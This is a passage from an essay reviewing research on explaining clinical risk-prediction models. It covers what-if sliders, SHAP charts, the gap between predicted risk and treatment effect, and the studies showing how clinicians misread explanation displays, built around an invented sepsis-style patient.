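Prospector also draws partial dependence plots, and one of them exposed a fault in the glucose data. The data scientists would have expected risk to rise with blood glucose, but the curve dipped at the average value. A histogram under the plot showed that most patients had exactly that value. Many glucose results were missing from the records and had been replaced with the average, so most patients' values were not measurements of their blood sugar. A single importance score for glucose could not have revealed the dip.

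### Why trying values should help, and why it might not

People often want an explanation of why one thing happened rather than another. Kölmel and colleagues compare this to a teacher who justifies a middling grade by saying what a higher one would have required. A doctor may want to know why the model raised an alert today but not yesterday, when the patient's lactate was 3. SHAP compares the patient with a baseline that the developers chose, whereas a slider lets the doctor choose the comparison.

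However, people may choose comparisons that are too simple. In 61 of the 72 trials with editable photographs, the participants in the bird study changed one part at a time and restored it before changing another. The menus allowed 64 versions of each photograph, but this method reaches only seven, including the original.

Changing one value at a time can also count a joint effect twice. Lowering only the invented patient's lactate to 1 removes 59.0 percentage points of risk, and lowering only the creatinine to 1 removes 50.8. These add up to 109.8 points, but the patient's risk is only 69.0%. Lowering both removes 64.3 points. Panigrahi and colleagues suggest limiting users to one edit at a time, because their participants could not separate the effects of several edits. This would make each result easier to interpret, but on a risk chart it would also prevent a clinician from seeing that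 lactate and creatinine interact.

Sliders also have the advantage of using familiar units. Clinicians know what a lactate of 3 means and are used to seeing risks as percentages. A nurse who has never heard of log-odds can understand a prediction falling from 69.0% to 45.0%. But this familiarity also makes it easy to mistake a lower prediction for the benefit of a treatment, and percentages make interactions harder to recognise.

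A slider also lets people test their guesses. The nurse who wrongly expected the alert to continue at a lactate of 3 could have moved the slider there and seen the alert stop. Kölmel and colleagues relate this to constructivist theories of education, in which people learn by simulating and testing hypotheses. They also cite work by Cabrera and colleagues on data scientists, who built up their understanding of an AI system by repeatedly finding new cases and revising their hypotheses.

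This only works if the guess is specific enough that the result could contradict it. A nurse who predicts only that lowering lactate will lower the risk will be right at every slider position, and will learn nothing about creatinine. Panigrahi and colleagues warn that people might keep editing until the explanation seems to match what they already believed. People can also test too few values. Someone who tried only a low and a high glucose in Prospector's example would have missed the dip between them, whereas a static response curve shows all the values at once.

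*Cross-Scale Spatial Reasoning* (2026), a framework for designing immersive learning environments, suggests asking learners to predict the result before changing a simulation and to explain it afterwards, so that they do not rely on trial and error. A risk display could prompt clinicians to guess the new risk before showing it. That might suit a training session, but they may not have time for it during a shift.

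Immediate feedback should help because people see the result while they still remember why they expected something else. But *Cross-Scale Spatial Reasoning* points out that observing a change is not the same as explaining it. The nurse would learn that her prediction was wrong, but not that the interaction with creatinine was the reason. Frequent updates can also be confusing and hard to keep track of, which Gathani and colleagues list as a challenge with the What-If Tool, a program for probing machine-learning models.

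Using the controls also takes effort. In *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset*, Bhattacharya, Ooge and colleagues (2023) found that some participants had trouble finding the interactive parts of the prototype. The researchers added icons and short descriptions, and made the mouse cursor change over anything interactive. Kölmel and colleagues argue that attention used to learn the controls is not available for the task, so people may learn to use the tool without learning how the system works.

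Designers can limit this effort by making interaction optional. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, propose starting with an initial explanation and letting people follow it up in different ways, because the best explanation depends on who is asking. Panigrahi and colleagues recommend a static default view that is informative enough on its own. For the invented patient, the default view could show the SHAP chart beside the lactate response curve, with optional sliders for seeing what happens when creatinine changes too.

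## Why a change in predicted risk is not the effect of treatment

When a doctor moves the invented patient's creatinine slider from 2 to 1, the predicted risk falls from 69.0% to 18.2%. A treatment that lowered the patient's creatinine to 1 would reduce the risk this much only if a patient whose creatinine falls to 1 because of treatment faces the same risk as one whose creatinine was 1 all along. The model may be accurate for every patient in the hospital's records, but nothing in it supports that assumption.

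A raised creatinine is mainly a sign of failing kidneys, and dialysis can clear creatinine from the blood without restoring the kidneys. Suppose that among patients with a lactate of 4, all those with a creatinine of 2 have failing kidneys and all those with a creatinine of 1 have healthy ones. Suppose also that the kidney failure causes the harm and that dialysis only clears creatinine.

| Patient with a lactate of 4 | Creatinine | Predicted risk | True risk |
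|---|---|---|---|
| Failing kidneys, before dialysis | 2 | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| Failing kidneys, after dialysis | 1 | 18.2% | 69.0% |
| Healthy kidneys | 1 | 18.2% | 18.2% |

Real dialysis also removes excess fluid and potassium, so it may well help the patient, but the slider gives no information about how much.

In the notation of causal inference, the model estimates the first of these probabilities, while the doctor needs the second:

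$$P(\text{deterioration} \mid L=4,\ C=1) \qquad P(\text{deterioration} \mid L=4,\ do(C=1))$$

The risk among patients who have a creatinine of 1 can differ from the risk if someone intervenes to set creatinine to 1, written *do*(creatinine = 1). This can happen when something outside the model, here the state of the kidneys, affects both creatinine and the outcome.

The slider also gives the same answer for treatments that work in different ways. Dialysis, intravenous fluids and stopping a drug that damages the kidneys could all lower creatinine, but with different effects on the patient. Fluids that restored blood flow might lower lactate too, and the model's risk with creatinine and lactate both at 1 is 4.7%, so changing creatinine alone can also make a treatment look less useful than it is. Lin, Sperrin and colleagues (2021) conclude in *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions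 under hypothetical interventions* that entering a hypothetical treatment into an ordinary prediction model will rarely, if ever, give the correct risk.

### The pull of the causal reading

Clinicians want to know what to do about a high score. When researchers showed cardiologists an explained risk score for patients with an irregular heartbeat, a key request was "Then what should I do?", according to *An Explainable AI Application (AF’fective) to Support Monitoring of Patients* (2025). Some explanations seem to answer that question. In a pilot study in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten doctors reviewed heart-disease predictions with statements such as "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%". They rated these statements 4.2 out of 5 for usefulness, and one said, "I can tell the patient what to change." But the 15% is only the change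 in the model's prediction when the cholesterol value is lowered. Lowering cholesterol may still be good advice, but the evidence for it comes from trials.

Researchers make the same mistake. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists causal claims from published papers, including that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon". No standard attribution method supports such a claim without strong extra assumptions about how the data arose.

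The wording of an explanation can create the error, as Tešić and Hahn (2022) showed in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*. They asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group learned only that an AI system predicted a salary below £30,000. A second group also read counterfactuals, such as that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. A third group heard nothing about AI.

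Participants who read the counterfactuals recommended the changes more strongly than either other group. Yet they did not expect a significantly closer link between those factors and salary than people who saw only the prediction, which suggests that the counterfactuals changed their beliefs about causes in particular. The effect was fairly small, but it appeared again in a second experiment with 271 people. The participants were not recruited as clinicians, and they read sentences instead of moving sliders. A slider lets people produce their own counterfactuals, so it could plausibly have a similar effect.

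### Patients who could not exist

Even as a description of the model, the new risk can be unreliable. As the example of the latest and highest lactate showed, changing one feature while a related one stays fixed can create a record that no patient could have. A combination can also be possible but absent from the training data. Suppose that in every patient the invented model learned from, lactate had risen by three units for each unit of creatinine. A different formula would then fit those patients equally well:

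$$\text{log-odds} = -3 + 2.3(C-1) + 0.5(L-1)(C-1)$$

Both formulas give 69.0% for a lactate of 4 and a creatinine of 2. For a lactate of 4 and a creatinine of 1, the original formula gives 18.2% and the second gives 4.7%. We can't tell from the data which is right, because they include no patient with those values. The doctor's slider would display the figure from whichever formula the training process happened to produce.

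Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, found a gap like this in records of 14,199 patients with pneumonia. Their model's risk curve for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. No patient had a recorded rate in that range because the database stored normal or unmeasured rates as 0, as it did for 91% of patients. If a clinician set a heart-rate slider to a healthy 80, the prediction would therefore not be based on any patient with that recorded rate. The database also stored 0 when a blood urea test was missing or assumed normal, and the model predicted lower risk for patients with a 0, probably because doctors do not order the test for patients who look well.

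### When treatment makes danger look safe

In the mid-1990s, an American project trained several models on pneumonia records to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit patients at high risk and treat the others at home. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe a similar model. Caruana and colleagues explain that patients with asthma did die less often than other patients with pneumonia, because they usually went straight to intensive care. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher.

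Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, scoring 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, where 0.5 is chance. Logistic regression had learned that asthma was protective, and the networks presumably had too. The researchers knew ways to correct this in the networks, but they could not tell what similar patterns the networks contained. For example, the networks might also have rated pregnant women as low-risk because these patients received aggressive care. The researchers chose logistic regression because anyone could see the faulty weight and change it.

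On a what-if display for such a model, switching asthma from "no" to "yes" would lower the predicted risk, and a doctor might send a patient with asthma home because the score was low. But the model would be predicting the risk for patients who receive the usual care, while the doctor was deciding whether to provide that care. *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases* (2026) makes the same distinction and notes that most available models in its field estimate prognosis under the care patients actually received.

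Predicted risk can fall as creatinine rises. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, modelled deaths in intensive care at a single hospital. In the most recent data, risk was highest for creatinine between 3 and 5 mg/dL and fell sharply at very high levels. Use of continuous dialysis rose steeply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. Moving a slider for this model from 4 to 8 could therefore lower a patient's predicted risk. Lengerich and colleagues warn that an automated system might even treat a high creatinine as a target.

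They also suggest that extending such treatment to patients with lower creatinine could save lives. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but a risk curve can only suggest it. Testing it takes randomised trials, and trials of earlier dialysis give it little support. *A Bayesian reanalysis of the Standard versus Accelerated Initiation of Renal-Replacement Therapy* (Zampieri, da Costa and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,927 critically ill patients with severe kidney injury. Doctors started dialysis within 12 hours for one group, and for the other waited until there was a conventional reason to start or the injury persisted. The estimated difference in deaths after 90 days was 0.13 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 3.3 points either way, and survivors in the early group were more likely to remain dependent on dialysis. A meta-analysis of ten trials, *Accelerated versus standard initiation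 of renal replacement therapy for critically ill patients*, also found no overall difference in deaths, but it did find fewer deaths among patients who received continuous dialysis, so the question is not entirely settled.

A model can also make a helpful treatment look harmful. Doctors give the sickest patients drugs that raise blood pressure, so a higher dose may predict death even when the drug is keeping the patient alive. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, and *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* lists it as one possible reason why these drugs, lactate and kidney failure matter so much in sepsis models. Lowering the dose with a slider would lower the predicted risk, but lowering the patient's actual dose could be fatal.

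### Passing a change through a causal graph

One response is to replace the ordinary risk model with a causal one. *Outcome-Explorer* (Hoque and Mueller, 2021) describes a display with arrows from causes to effects and a knob for every input. When a user sets an input, the software recalculates the inputs that depend on it. It also blurs the arrows leading into the chosen input, since that input's usual causes no longer determine its value.

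Hoque and Mueller compared the graph with SHAP charts plus input boxes. Eighteen people without machine-learning expertise used both, on data about house prices and diabetes. They had to reach a target prediction, such as lowering a predicted house price from $35,000 to $25,000, while making as few changes as possible and keeping them small. Both displays used predictions from the same causal model, so neither had an advantage in accuracy.

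| Average per participant | SHAP and input boxes | Causal graph |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to inputs that could not affect the result | 5.68 | 3.00 |
| All changes | 12.74 | 10.21 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 7 | 4.34 | 6.11 |

The differences in wasted changes and self-rated understanding were statistically significant, but the difference in total changes was not. Neither trust nor speed improved. Participants using SHAP kept changing inputs shown as having zero importance, partly because they suspected indirect effects. With the graph, a missing or blurred arrow showed participants that an input had no effect. The experiment therefore shows that information about causal structure helps people avoid wasted changes, but it can't separate the benefit of that information from the benefit of the interactive design.

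The experiment also did not test whether the changes would work on a real house or patient. That depends on whether the graph is correct. If the graph for the invented patient has arrows from kidney failure to both creatinine and deterioration, and none from creatinine to deterioration, lowering creatinine leaves the risk unchanged. If someone mistakenly draws an arrow from creatinine to deterioration, the same adjustment lowers the risk, and the display looks just as convincing.

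Data alone often can't show which graph is right, because several can fit equally well. Hoque and Mueller let experts redraw the arrows using their own knowledge, and acknowledge that a missing common cause can make an effect look too strong or too weak. Their graphs are limited to roughly five to nine variables, far fewer than the 55 features in the ward model described earlier. Later work such as *Causal SHAP* (2025) builds causal relationships into attributions, and its tests include artificial data with a known causal structure, which patient records lack.

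### Using the slider to check the model

What-if controls can help people check whether a model estimates risk sensibly, even if they cannot guide treatment. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, reject the view that prediction models without a causal basis are futile or harmful, because such models are meant to estimate who is at risk. Caruana and colleagues traced the odd heart-rate curve to a fault in the database, much as the dip in Prospector's glucose curve had exposed missing measurements. Caruana's model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which researchers on the original project had not noticed.

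Whether such a pattern is a fault depends on the model's purpose. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) called the pneumonia model good for health insurers but said it needed repair before doctors used it to choose treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under existing care. *From algorithms to action* (2024) warns that many cancer models found accurate in validation could still cause harm if doctors used them to decide treatment.

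Checking a model with a slider works best when the error is surprising, as with asthma. But a doctor would expect the invented patient's predicted risk to fall with creatinine, and so would not question the drop, even though it is weak evidence of what dialysis would do. Surprising responses can also be false alarms. Lengerich and colleagues note that some apparent jumps in a risk curve may be due to sparse data, and they retrain their model on resampled records to see where its curves are uncertain.

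### What safeguards can prevent

Designers can limit a slider to the range of values in the training data. This blocks extreme inputs, but in the pneumonia data it would still have allowed a heart rate of 80, which lies between recorded values. Limits on individual sliders also allow combinations that never occur, such as the lactate of 4 with a creatinine of 1 in the example above.

A warning about sparse data can cover combinations of values as well as single values. Outcome-Explorer has a "realism meter" that compares the edited record with clusters of similar records and rates it from rare to common. Its formula measures how much better the record fits one cluster than the others, so the meter could rate a record as common even if it is far from every cluster. Hoque and Mueller hid the meter during their user study, so its effect on users is unknown. Even a perfect meter might not prevent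 the dialysis mistake, because patients with a lactate of 4 and healthy kidneys may be common.

Locking features such as age and past diagnoses stops clinicians from exploring changes that no treatment could make. But locking the asthma setting would also have prevented anyone from finding the asthma fault by changing that setting. And if age is locked but creatinine can be changed, clinicians may assume creatinine is a suitable target for treatment. Separate modes would avoid some of these problems, with every feature unlocked for people auditing the model and fewer unlocked for clinicians at the bedside.

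Accurate labels, such as "Predicted risk for a patient with these values" rather than "Effect of lowering creatinine", address the causal mistake directly. In their second experiment, Tešić and Hahn gave some participants a note saying that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations did not show what causes a higher salary. Participants who read the note with the counterfactuals recommended the changes less strongly than those who read the counterfactuals alone, and no more strongly than those who saw only the prediction.

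That is encouraging, but the note had its own page and participants saw a reminder before answering questions. A small caption that a nurse sees many times a shift may have less effect. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) argues that explanations should come with cards, giving the example of a doctor who could misread SHAP values for heart disease as real-world causes.

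None of these safeguards shows a clinician which treatment to choose. A display that did so would need estimates of treatment effects, which developers can take from trials and combine with a patient's predicted risk. Developers can also try to estimate treatment effects from patient records, under strong assumptions about what influenced each treatment decision. Among more than 5,000 search results up to the end of 2019, Lin and colleagues found only 13 papers on models that predict risk under a hypothetical treatment. Methods for validating such models were still at an early stage.

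## How unfamiliar static charts are misread

Clinicians can misread a risk chart before they draw any conclusion about treatment. They may not know the unit the bars are in, or they may mistake the rows of a table for successive lab results. Researchers who show clinicians static explanations usually ask which ones they like. A few have also recorded mistakes, and in two of those studies clinicians had the most trouble with the chart they liked best.

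### The heatmap that clinicians preferred

Intensive-care doctors often have little warning that a patient will need a breathing tube. For *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care*, Xian, Mehandjiev and colleagues (2026) built a model that estimates this risk for the next hour. It uses ten measurements, including heart rate and the concentration of oxygen the patient is breathing, from each of the previous six hours. Standard SHAP charts suit this model poorly because they don't show how a measurement has changed, so the researchers designed three that include time: a force plot, a bar chart and a heatmap, which combined the patient's measurements with their SHAP values in one grid.

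Xian and colleagues showed the charts to clinicians in an online survey and kept 206 of the 217 responses after quality checks. The survey included seven multiple-choice questions about what the charts showed.

| Chart | Correct answers | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Force plot | 92% | 30% |
| Bar chart | 90% | 15% |
| Heatmap | 76% | About 55% |

The difference in error rates between the force plot and the bar chart is too small to mean much. The heatmap's higher error rate is harder to dismiss, because clinicians got about one in four answers wrong with it and no more than one in ten wrong with the others. Yet they also rated the heatmap highest for usefulness and ease of use, so a hospital that chose a display by asking its staff would have picked the one they misread most often.

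Xian and colleagues explain the preference by "cognitive fit", the idea that a display works best when its form matches the task. Clinicians already look for trends in vital signs, and the heatmap shows those trends next to the model's SHAP values. With the other two charts, they have to find the measurements elsewhere and connect them to the SHAP values in their heads. This may well be why they liked the heatmap, but a better fit should also have made it easier to read correctly, and it did not.

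The heatmap also has more to misread, since ten measurements over six hours make 60 cells, each with a measurement and a contribution. A clinician could reasonably want all that information on the ward and still need practice to use it. On this view, clinicians preferred the chart they thought was worth learning, and their scores show how much they had learned after a few minutes.

Some of the gap between the charts' scores may come from differences in the questions. Asking for the same fact from each chart would make the comparison fairer. The average score over all seven questions was 78%, but it would have been about 80% even if five had been about the heatmap and one about each of the other charts. Either some questions weren't included in the three charts' scores, or the researchers calculated the average in another way.

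A short survey measures first impressions, but an intensive-care nurse might see the same heatmap hundreds of times, and practice could remove the errors or turn them into habits. Xian and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. This gave them far more participants than most studies of clinicians have, but people answering at home can't examine a patient or be corrected by a colleague. The survey is good evidence that health workers can like a chart they misread, but weaker evidence of how often experienced intensive-care staff would misread it at work.

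### Hypothetical patients mistaken for a trend

In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist in Germany and showed them a prototype that warns of decompensation, a worsening of heart failure that can put a patient in hospital. Its model uses seven blood values, including lactate, creatinine and NT-proBNP, a marker of strain on the heart. Participants saw three explanations of the same prediction: a SHAP bar chart, a table of counterfactuals, and a two-condition rule produced by the Anchors method. The interviewers briefly explained how to read each one before asking about it.

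Six of the 15 participants still mistook the rows of the counterfactual table for a time series at first. The paper reports this as "8|6", meaning eight remarks by six people. Its other counts use the same format, so readers who take the first number for a headcount will overestimate how common a view was.

Hospital software often lists lab results in a grid, with the same tests repeated on different dates. A table of counterfactuals looks almost identical. For the invented patient, it might contain these values:

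| Lactate | Creatinine | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 69.0% |
| 3 | 2 | 45.0% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 47.0% |
| 3.5 | 1.8 | 47.3% |

Only the top row describes the patient. Each of the other three shows a different hypothetical way of bringing the risk below the 50% alert line. A doctor who reads the four rows as successive days would think the risk fell below the line on the second day and stayed there, and might move on to someone else while the patient's risk is still 69.0%.

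Clinicians may be especially prone to this mistake because they look for trends, so they are likely to read several rows of changing lab values as a trajectory. One cardiologist told Haas and colleagues that for several blood values the trajectory matters more than a single result. Another said that a risk of 83% meant little on its own, but that a tenfold rise would make him call the patient immediately.

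The SHAP chart confused slightly more people than the table did. Seven participants were unsure what it meant, mostly because of its axis labels and units. One cardiologist said, "I have to admit, I don't know what a SHAP value is." Even so, 12 of the 15 ranked SHAP first. After a brief explanation, most participants called the chart intuitive and praised its bars and colours. The interviewers did not then test their understanding, so participants may have felt they understood the chart when they did not.

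An earlier study of software for patients with motor neurone disease, *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life* (2022), also concluded that clinicians could not understand SHAP values well enough without a spoken explanation.

The Anchors rule caused the least confusion, perhaps because it contained so little information, although four participants did not know where its thresholds came from. It was also the least popular, and ten participants complained that it was too simple or added little to what they already knew. It covered every risk from 67% to 100%, so it could not help a doctor decide which of two high-risk patients to see first.

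One cardiologist could tell from the counterfactuals that NT-proBNP mattered a lot, but said he couldn't infer how much creatinine or lactate mattered. Two others disagreed about whether the table could guide treatment. One thought it showed which therapies to pursue, while the other feared that a counterfactual with higher haemoglobin might lead someone to give an unnecessary transfusion. Both understood that the rows were hypothetical, so clearer row labels would not settle their disagreement.

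### Favourites and ratings

In the survey by Brown and colleagues, attributions had the strongest effects, but most of the evidence is the clinicians' own ratings. Participants rated, from −2 to +2, how well they understood each explanation and whether it had increased their trust in the model and their understanding of how it made predictions. The only behavioural measure was a ranking of the five features that best indicated to them that the patient was at high risk, which participants made before seeing any explanation and could revise after each one.

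| Average | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated increase in trust | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Self-rated increase in understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Features whose rank changed | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions scored higher on all three measures, and the differences were statistically significant. In the final general ratings, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer significant, but participants still felt that attributions had influenced them most.

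The ranking task suited attribution charts because they already give each feature an importance score, while a reader has to work out a ranking from a counterfactual or a rule. Brown and colleagues also added to each attribution chart any feature that appeared in the other two explanations, so the chart always showed at least as many features as either of them. The task had no correct ranking, so a changed ranking was not necessarily a better one. The model had also flagged all five patients as high-risk, so the clinicians never had to decide whether an alert was wrong.

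Asking people whether an explanation increased their understanding may also encourage them to say yes. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023) reports a study that compared people's ratings of a model's output with and without an explanation. The explanation made no significant difference to their satisfaction, trust or self-rated understanding.

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues asked ten doctors in Pavia to judge predictions about whether patients with COVID-19 needed a hospital bed. For each patient, the doctors saw a SHAP chart, a small decision tree and a Bayesian network (a diagram of how variables affect one another's probabilities). The doctors chose SHAP as the most suitable explanation in 58% of cases. Two doctors who thought aloud during the task spent an average of 17 seconds on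 each SHAP chart and more than 30 on each tree.

The doctors read quickly, but they accepted most of the model's wrong predictions. Each judged ten predictions, five of them wrong, and together they agreed with 86%. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must also have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones. However, Bergomi and colleagues counted a prediction as wrong when it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and some of those cases were probably borderline. The five correct predictions also came first, which gave the doctors time to start trusting the model. They saw all three explanations before saying whether they agreed, so we can't tell how much SHAP contributed, or whether they would have agreed as often with no explanation.

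Familiarity seems to affect preferences too. Infectious disease specialists chose SHAP in 72% of cases, but emergency doctors chose it in 44% and the tree in 36%. One emergency doctor liked the trees because they resembled his own mental flowcharts.

A chart can also be unpopular because its features mean little to clinicians. *CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that identifies people at high risk of psychosis from transcripts of psychiatric interviews. Its standard SHAP charts use single words as features. Twenty-eight psychiatrists, psychologists and trained research assistants rated seven formats for interpretability on a five-point scale.

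| Format | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of words | 2.18 |
| Transcript with words shaded by SHAP value | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptoms | 3.71 |
| One short narrative | 4.08 |
| Several narratives | 4.21 |
| The most influential sentences | 4.25 |
| Bar chart of symptoms with a narrative | 4.32 |

The two bar charts use the same attribution method, but one groups the words into symptoms that clinicians already assess. Familiarity with the features shown may also explain why clinicians liked a heatmap in the intubation survey and disliked one here. An intensive-care nurse can interpret a cell for heart rate at a particular hour, but a psychiatrist can learn almost nothing from a shaded "really" in a transcript.

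The written formats scored highest, but Fong and colleagues did not test whether people understood them correctly. A language model wrote the narratives, and an automated check found that 6.76% of their statements contradicted the source. The bars may be hard to interpret, but they show the attributions exactly, while a fluent narrative can add mistakes that the reader has no reason to suspect.

Written explanations can also change what clinicians do. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations*, Hur, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 63 surgeons and physicians a model's advice about ordering blood before an operation. One group saw only the advice, a second also saw a SHAP plot, and a third saw the advice, the plot and a written clinical explanation. The third group moved furthest towards the advice, which is a benefit only when the advice is right. Because the written explanation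 also added information, the trial can't show whether that information or the written form persuaded the doctors.

### Separating content from format

In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effects of content and format. They recruited 94 members of the public and 69 medical students and used QCancer, a tool that estimates cancer risk from a patient's symptoms and history. Everyone saw SHAP charts. Half also saw charts from a simpler method, Occlusion-1, and the other half saw the Occlusion-1 results as a list of sentences.

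Occlusion-1 measures how far the prediction moves when one feature is returned to its baseline value, which is the change a clinician would see by dragging that feature's slider to the baseline. For the invented patient, lactate's contribution is 59.0 percentage points under Occlusion-1 and 36.3 under SHAP.

Participants rated how well they thought they understood each explanation, from 0 to 10.

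| Average rating | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Occlusion-1 chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| Occlusion-1 text | 6.55 | 6.73 |

Among the public, format mattered more than content. The Occlusion-1 chart did no better than the SHAP chart, but the same Occlusion-1 numbers scored about a point higher as text. Rago and colleagues suggest that a preference for text may explain the whole advantage of Occlusion-1, because only the text version scored significantly higher than SHAP in both groups. The students' ratings don't fit that explanation well, because they rated the Occlusion-1 chart and text almost equally, and both above SHAP. A preference for simpler content would produce that pattern. With 69 students, the study was too small to show which explanation is right. It also had no written version of SHAP, because the researchers saw no fair way to put SHAP's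 averaging into a readable sentence.

They also tested whether people knew what the percentages meant. Most participants could find the most important feature. In at least three cases out of four, 72% of the public and 86% of the students named it correctly. On the next page, they had to choose the right description of a feature's percentage from four options, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Rago and colleagues report the results as odds, which convert to these approximate percentages:

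| Chose the right description | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 32% | 24% |
| Occlusion-1 | 24% | 39% |

Only the students' score for Occlusion-1 was reliably better than guessing, even though every explanation came with a note saying what the percentages meant. Participants read the bars correctly but did not learn what they measured.

The test may have underestimated how well participants understood SHAP. One of the answers scored as wrong described the percentage as "the portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature". That is close to correct for SHAP, because the shares add up to the difference between the patient's risk and the baseline risk.

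For Occlusion-1, the same answer is badly wrong. One of the fictional patients was a 65-year-old heavy smoker with difficulty swallowing and a predicted cancer risk of 31.9%. According to the text explanation, difficulty swallowing increased the risk by 30.8%, age by 28.7%, indigestion by 22.1%, smoking by 17.7% and loss of appetite by 11.3%, while her body mass index lowered it by 2.2%. These add up to 108.4 percentage points, more than three times her total risk. Each figure is correct by itself. Without the difficulty swallowing, for example, her predicted risk would fall from 31.9% to 1.1%. But together the figures count joint effects more than once, as happens when sliders are moved one at a time.

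### Four reading errors and their cures

The mistakes in these studies fall into four groups. None of the researchers compared a label with an interactive control for correcting the same mistake, so the last two columns of the table are inferences from how each mistake arises. The table leaves out wrong conclusions drawn from a correctly read chart, such as treating a prediction as the effect of a drug.

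| Error | Example | Would a label do? | Could interaction cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong axis or unit | Reading a SHAP bar of 2.25 as 2.25 percentage points | Often, with some teaching | It avoids the unit but does not explain it |
| Wrong time order | Reading counterfactuals as later lab results | Yes | Yes, but a label is simpler |
| Wrong baseline | Reading "below the average patient" as "normal" | Partly | Yes, if the user can change the baseline |
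| Too much to combine | Losing track of values, contributions and times | No | Possibly, if earlier results stay visible |

A label may not be enough to explain an unfamiliar unit. The German cardiologists seemed satisfied with a sentence or two of explanation, but participants in the QCancer experiment had a written note and still could not say what the percentages meant. Someone who can answer questions may be able to explain the unit when a printed note does not.

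Some units are also harder to explain than others. Brown and colleagues rescaled their attributions, so a bar of 4.5 for oxygen delivery meant that its contribution was 4.5 standard deviations above average. Zero means an average contribution rather than none, so a feature that raised the risk slightly could have a negative bar. A nurse would not learn what the bars mean from a short axis title or from using a slider.

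Mistaking counterfactuals for a time series should be the easiest error to fix. Designers could put the patient's real results in a separate box, head the other rows "Alternatives that have not happened", and print only the values that differ. A what-if control should also prevent the mistake, since people know they moved the slider. But if a doctor sets lactate to 3 on a shared screen and walks away, a colleague may mistake the 45.0% displayed for the patient's latest risk, so the edited prediction needs a label too.

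Errors about the baseline are harder to notice because the chart looks sensible. One nurse in the German study said the SHAP chart would be complete if it included normal ranges, but SHAP's baseline is not a normal range and may come from a group of very ill patients. In the German data, 95 of the 173 records came from patients with decompensation, so a baseline drawn from all the records would be a risk of about 55%.

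Suppose the reference patient in the invented model has a lactate of 5 and a creatinine of 1. For the invented patient, lactate's share is then −0.75 and creatinine's is 2.55. The chart would show a blue bar for the invented patient's lactate of 4, which would make it look reassuring, but the bar only means that the reference patient's lactate was higher.

The charts in the QCancer experiment sensibly printed each baseline value in grey beside the patient's own. For the invented patient, "4, compared with 5" would at least show why the lactate bar is blue. Interaction could do more if clinicians could switch the comparison from the average intensive-care patient to a healthy adult. They would see the lactate bar change from blue to red while the predicted risk stayed at 69.0%, and might realise that the bar shows a comparison. They would not learn this from a lactate slider, which starts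 from the patient's own values and never uses the baseline.

A clinician may understand every part of a display but be unable to hold the parts in mind together, and labels can't solve that problem. Seven of the 15 participants in the German study said the digits in the counterfactual table made it complex or slow to read. With the force plot and bar chart in the intubation survey, clinicians had to match each contribution with a measurement shown elsewhere. The heatmap removed that step, but by putting more information into one picture. An interactive version could let clinicians filter a crowded heatmap and point at a cell to see its exact values.

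What-if controls show less on the screen, which can leave clinicians with more to remember. To notice the interaction between lactate and creatinine, a clinician has to compare four predicted risks, but a slider shows only one at a time. A small static table would show all four, as would an interactive display that kept a record of each setting the clinician had tried.

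## Whether control or extra information improves understanding

Suppose researchers show one group of nurses the invented patient's SHAP chart and another group the same chart with a lactate slider, then ask both groups whether the alert would stop at a lactate of 3. A nurse with the slider may already have seen the risk fall to 45.0%. A nurse with only the chart has to work from a bar of 2.25, which leads to the wrong answer. If the slider group scores higher, the nurses may have learned something by moving the slider, or the slider may simply have displayed a fact missing from the chart. Printing "At a lactate of 3, the risk would be 45.0%" under the static chart might have worked just as well.

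Whether control or extra information improves understanding matters to a hospital because a printed line or response curve is cheaper to build than a slider and quicker to read. To separate the two effects, researchers need to give every group access to the same facts and vary only how people obtain them, a condition called informational parity. Kölmel and colleagues point out that many earlier comparisons lacked it. Most of the relevant experiments also tested students, members of the public or data scientists, so they are only indirect evidence about clinicians.

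### An early disagreement

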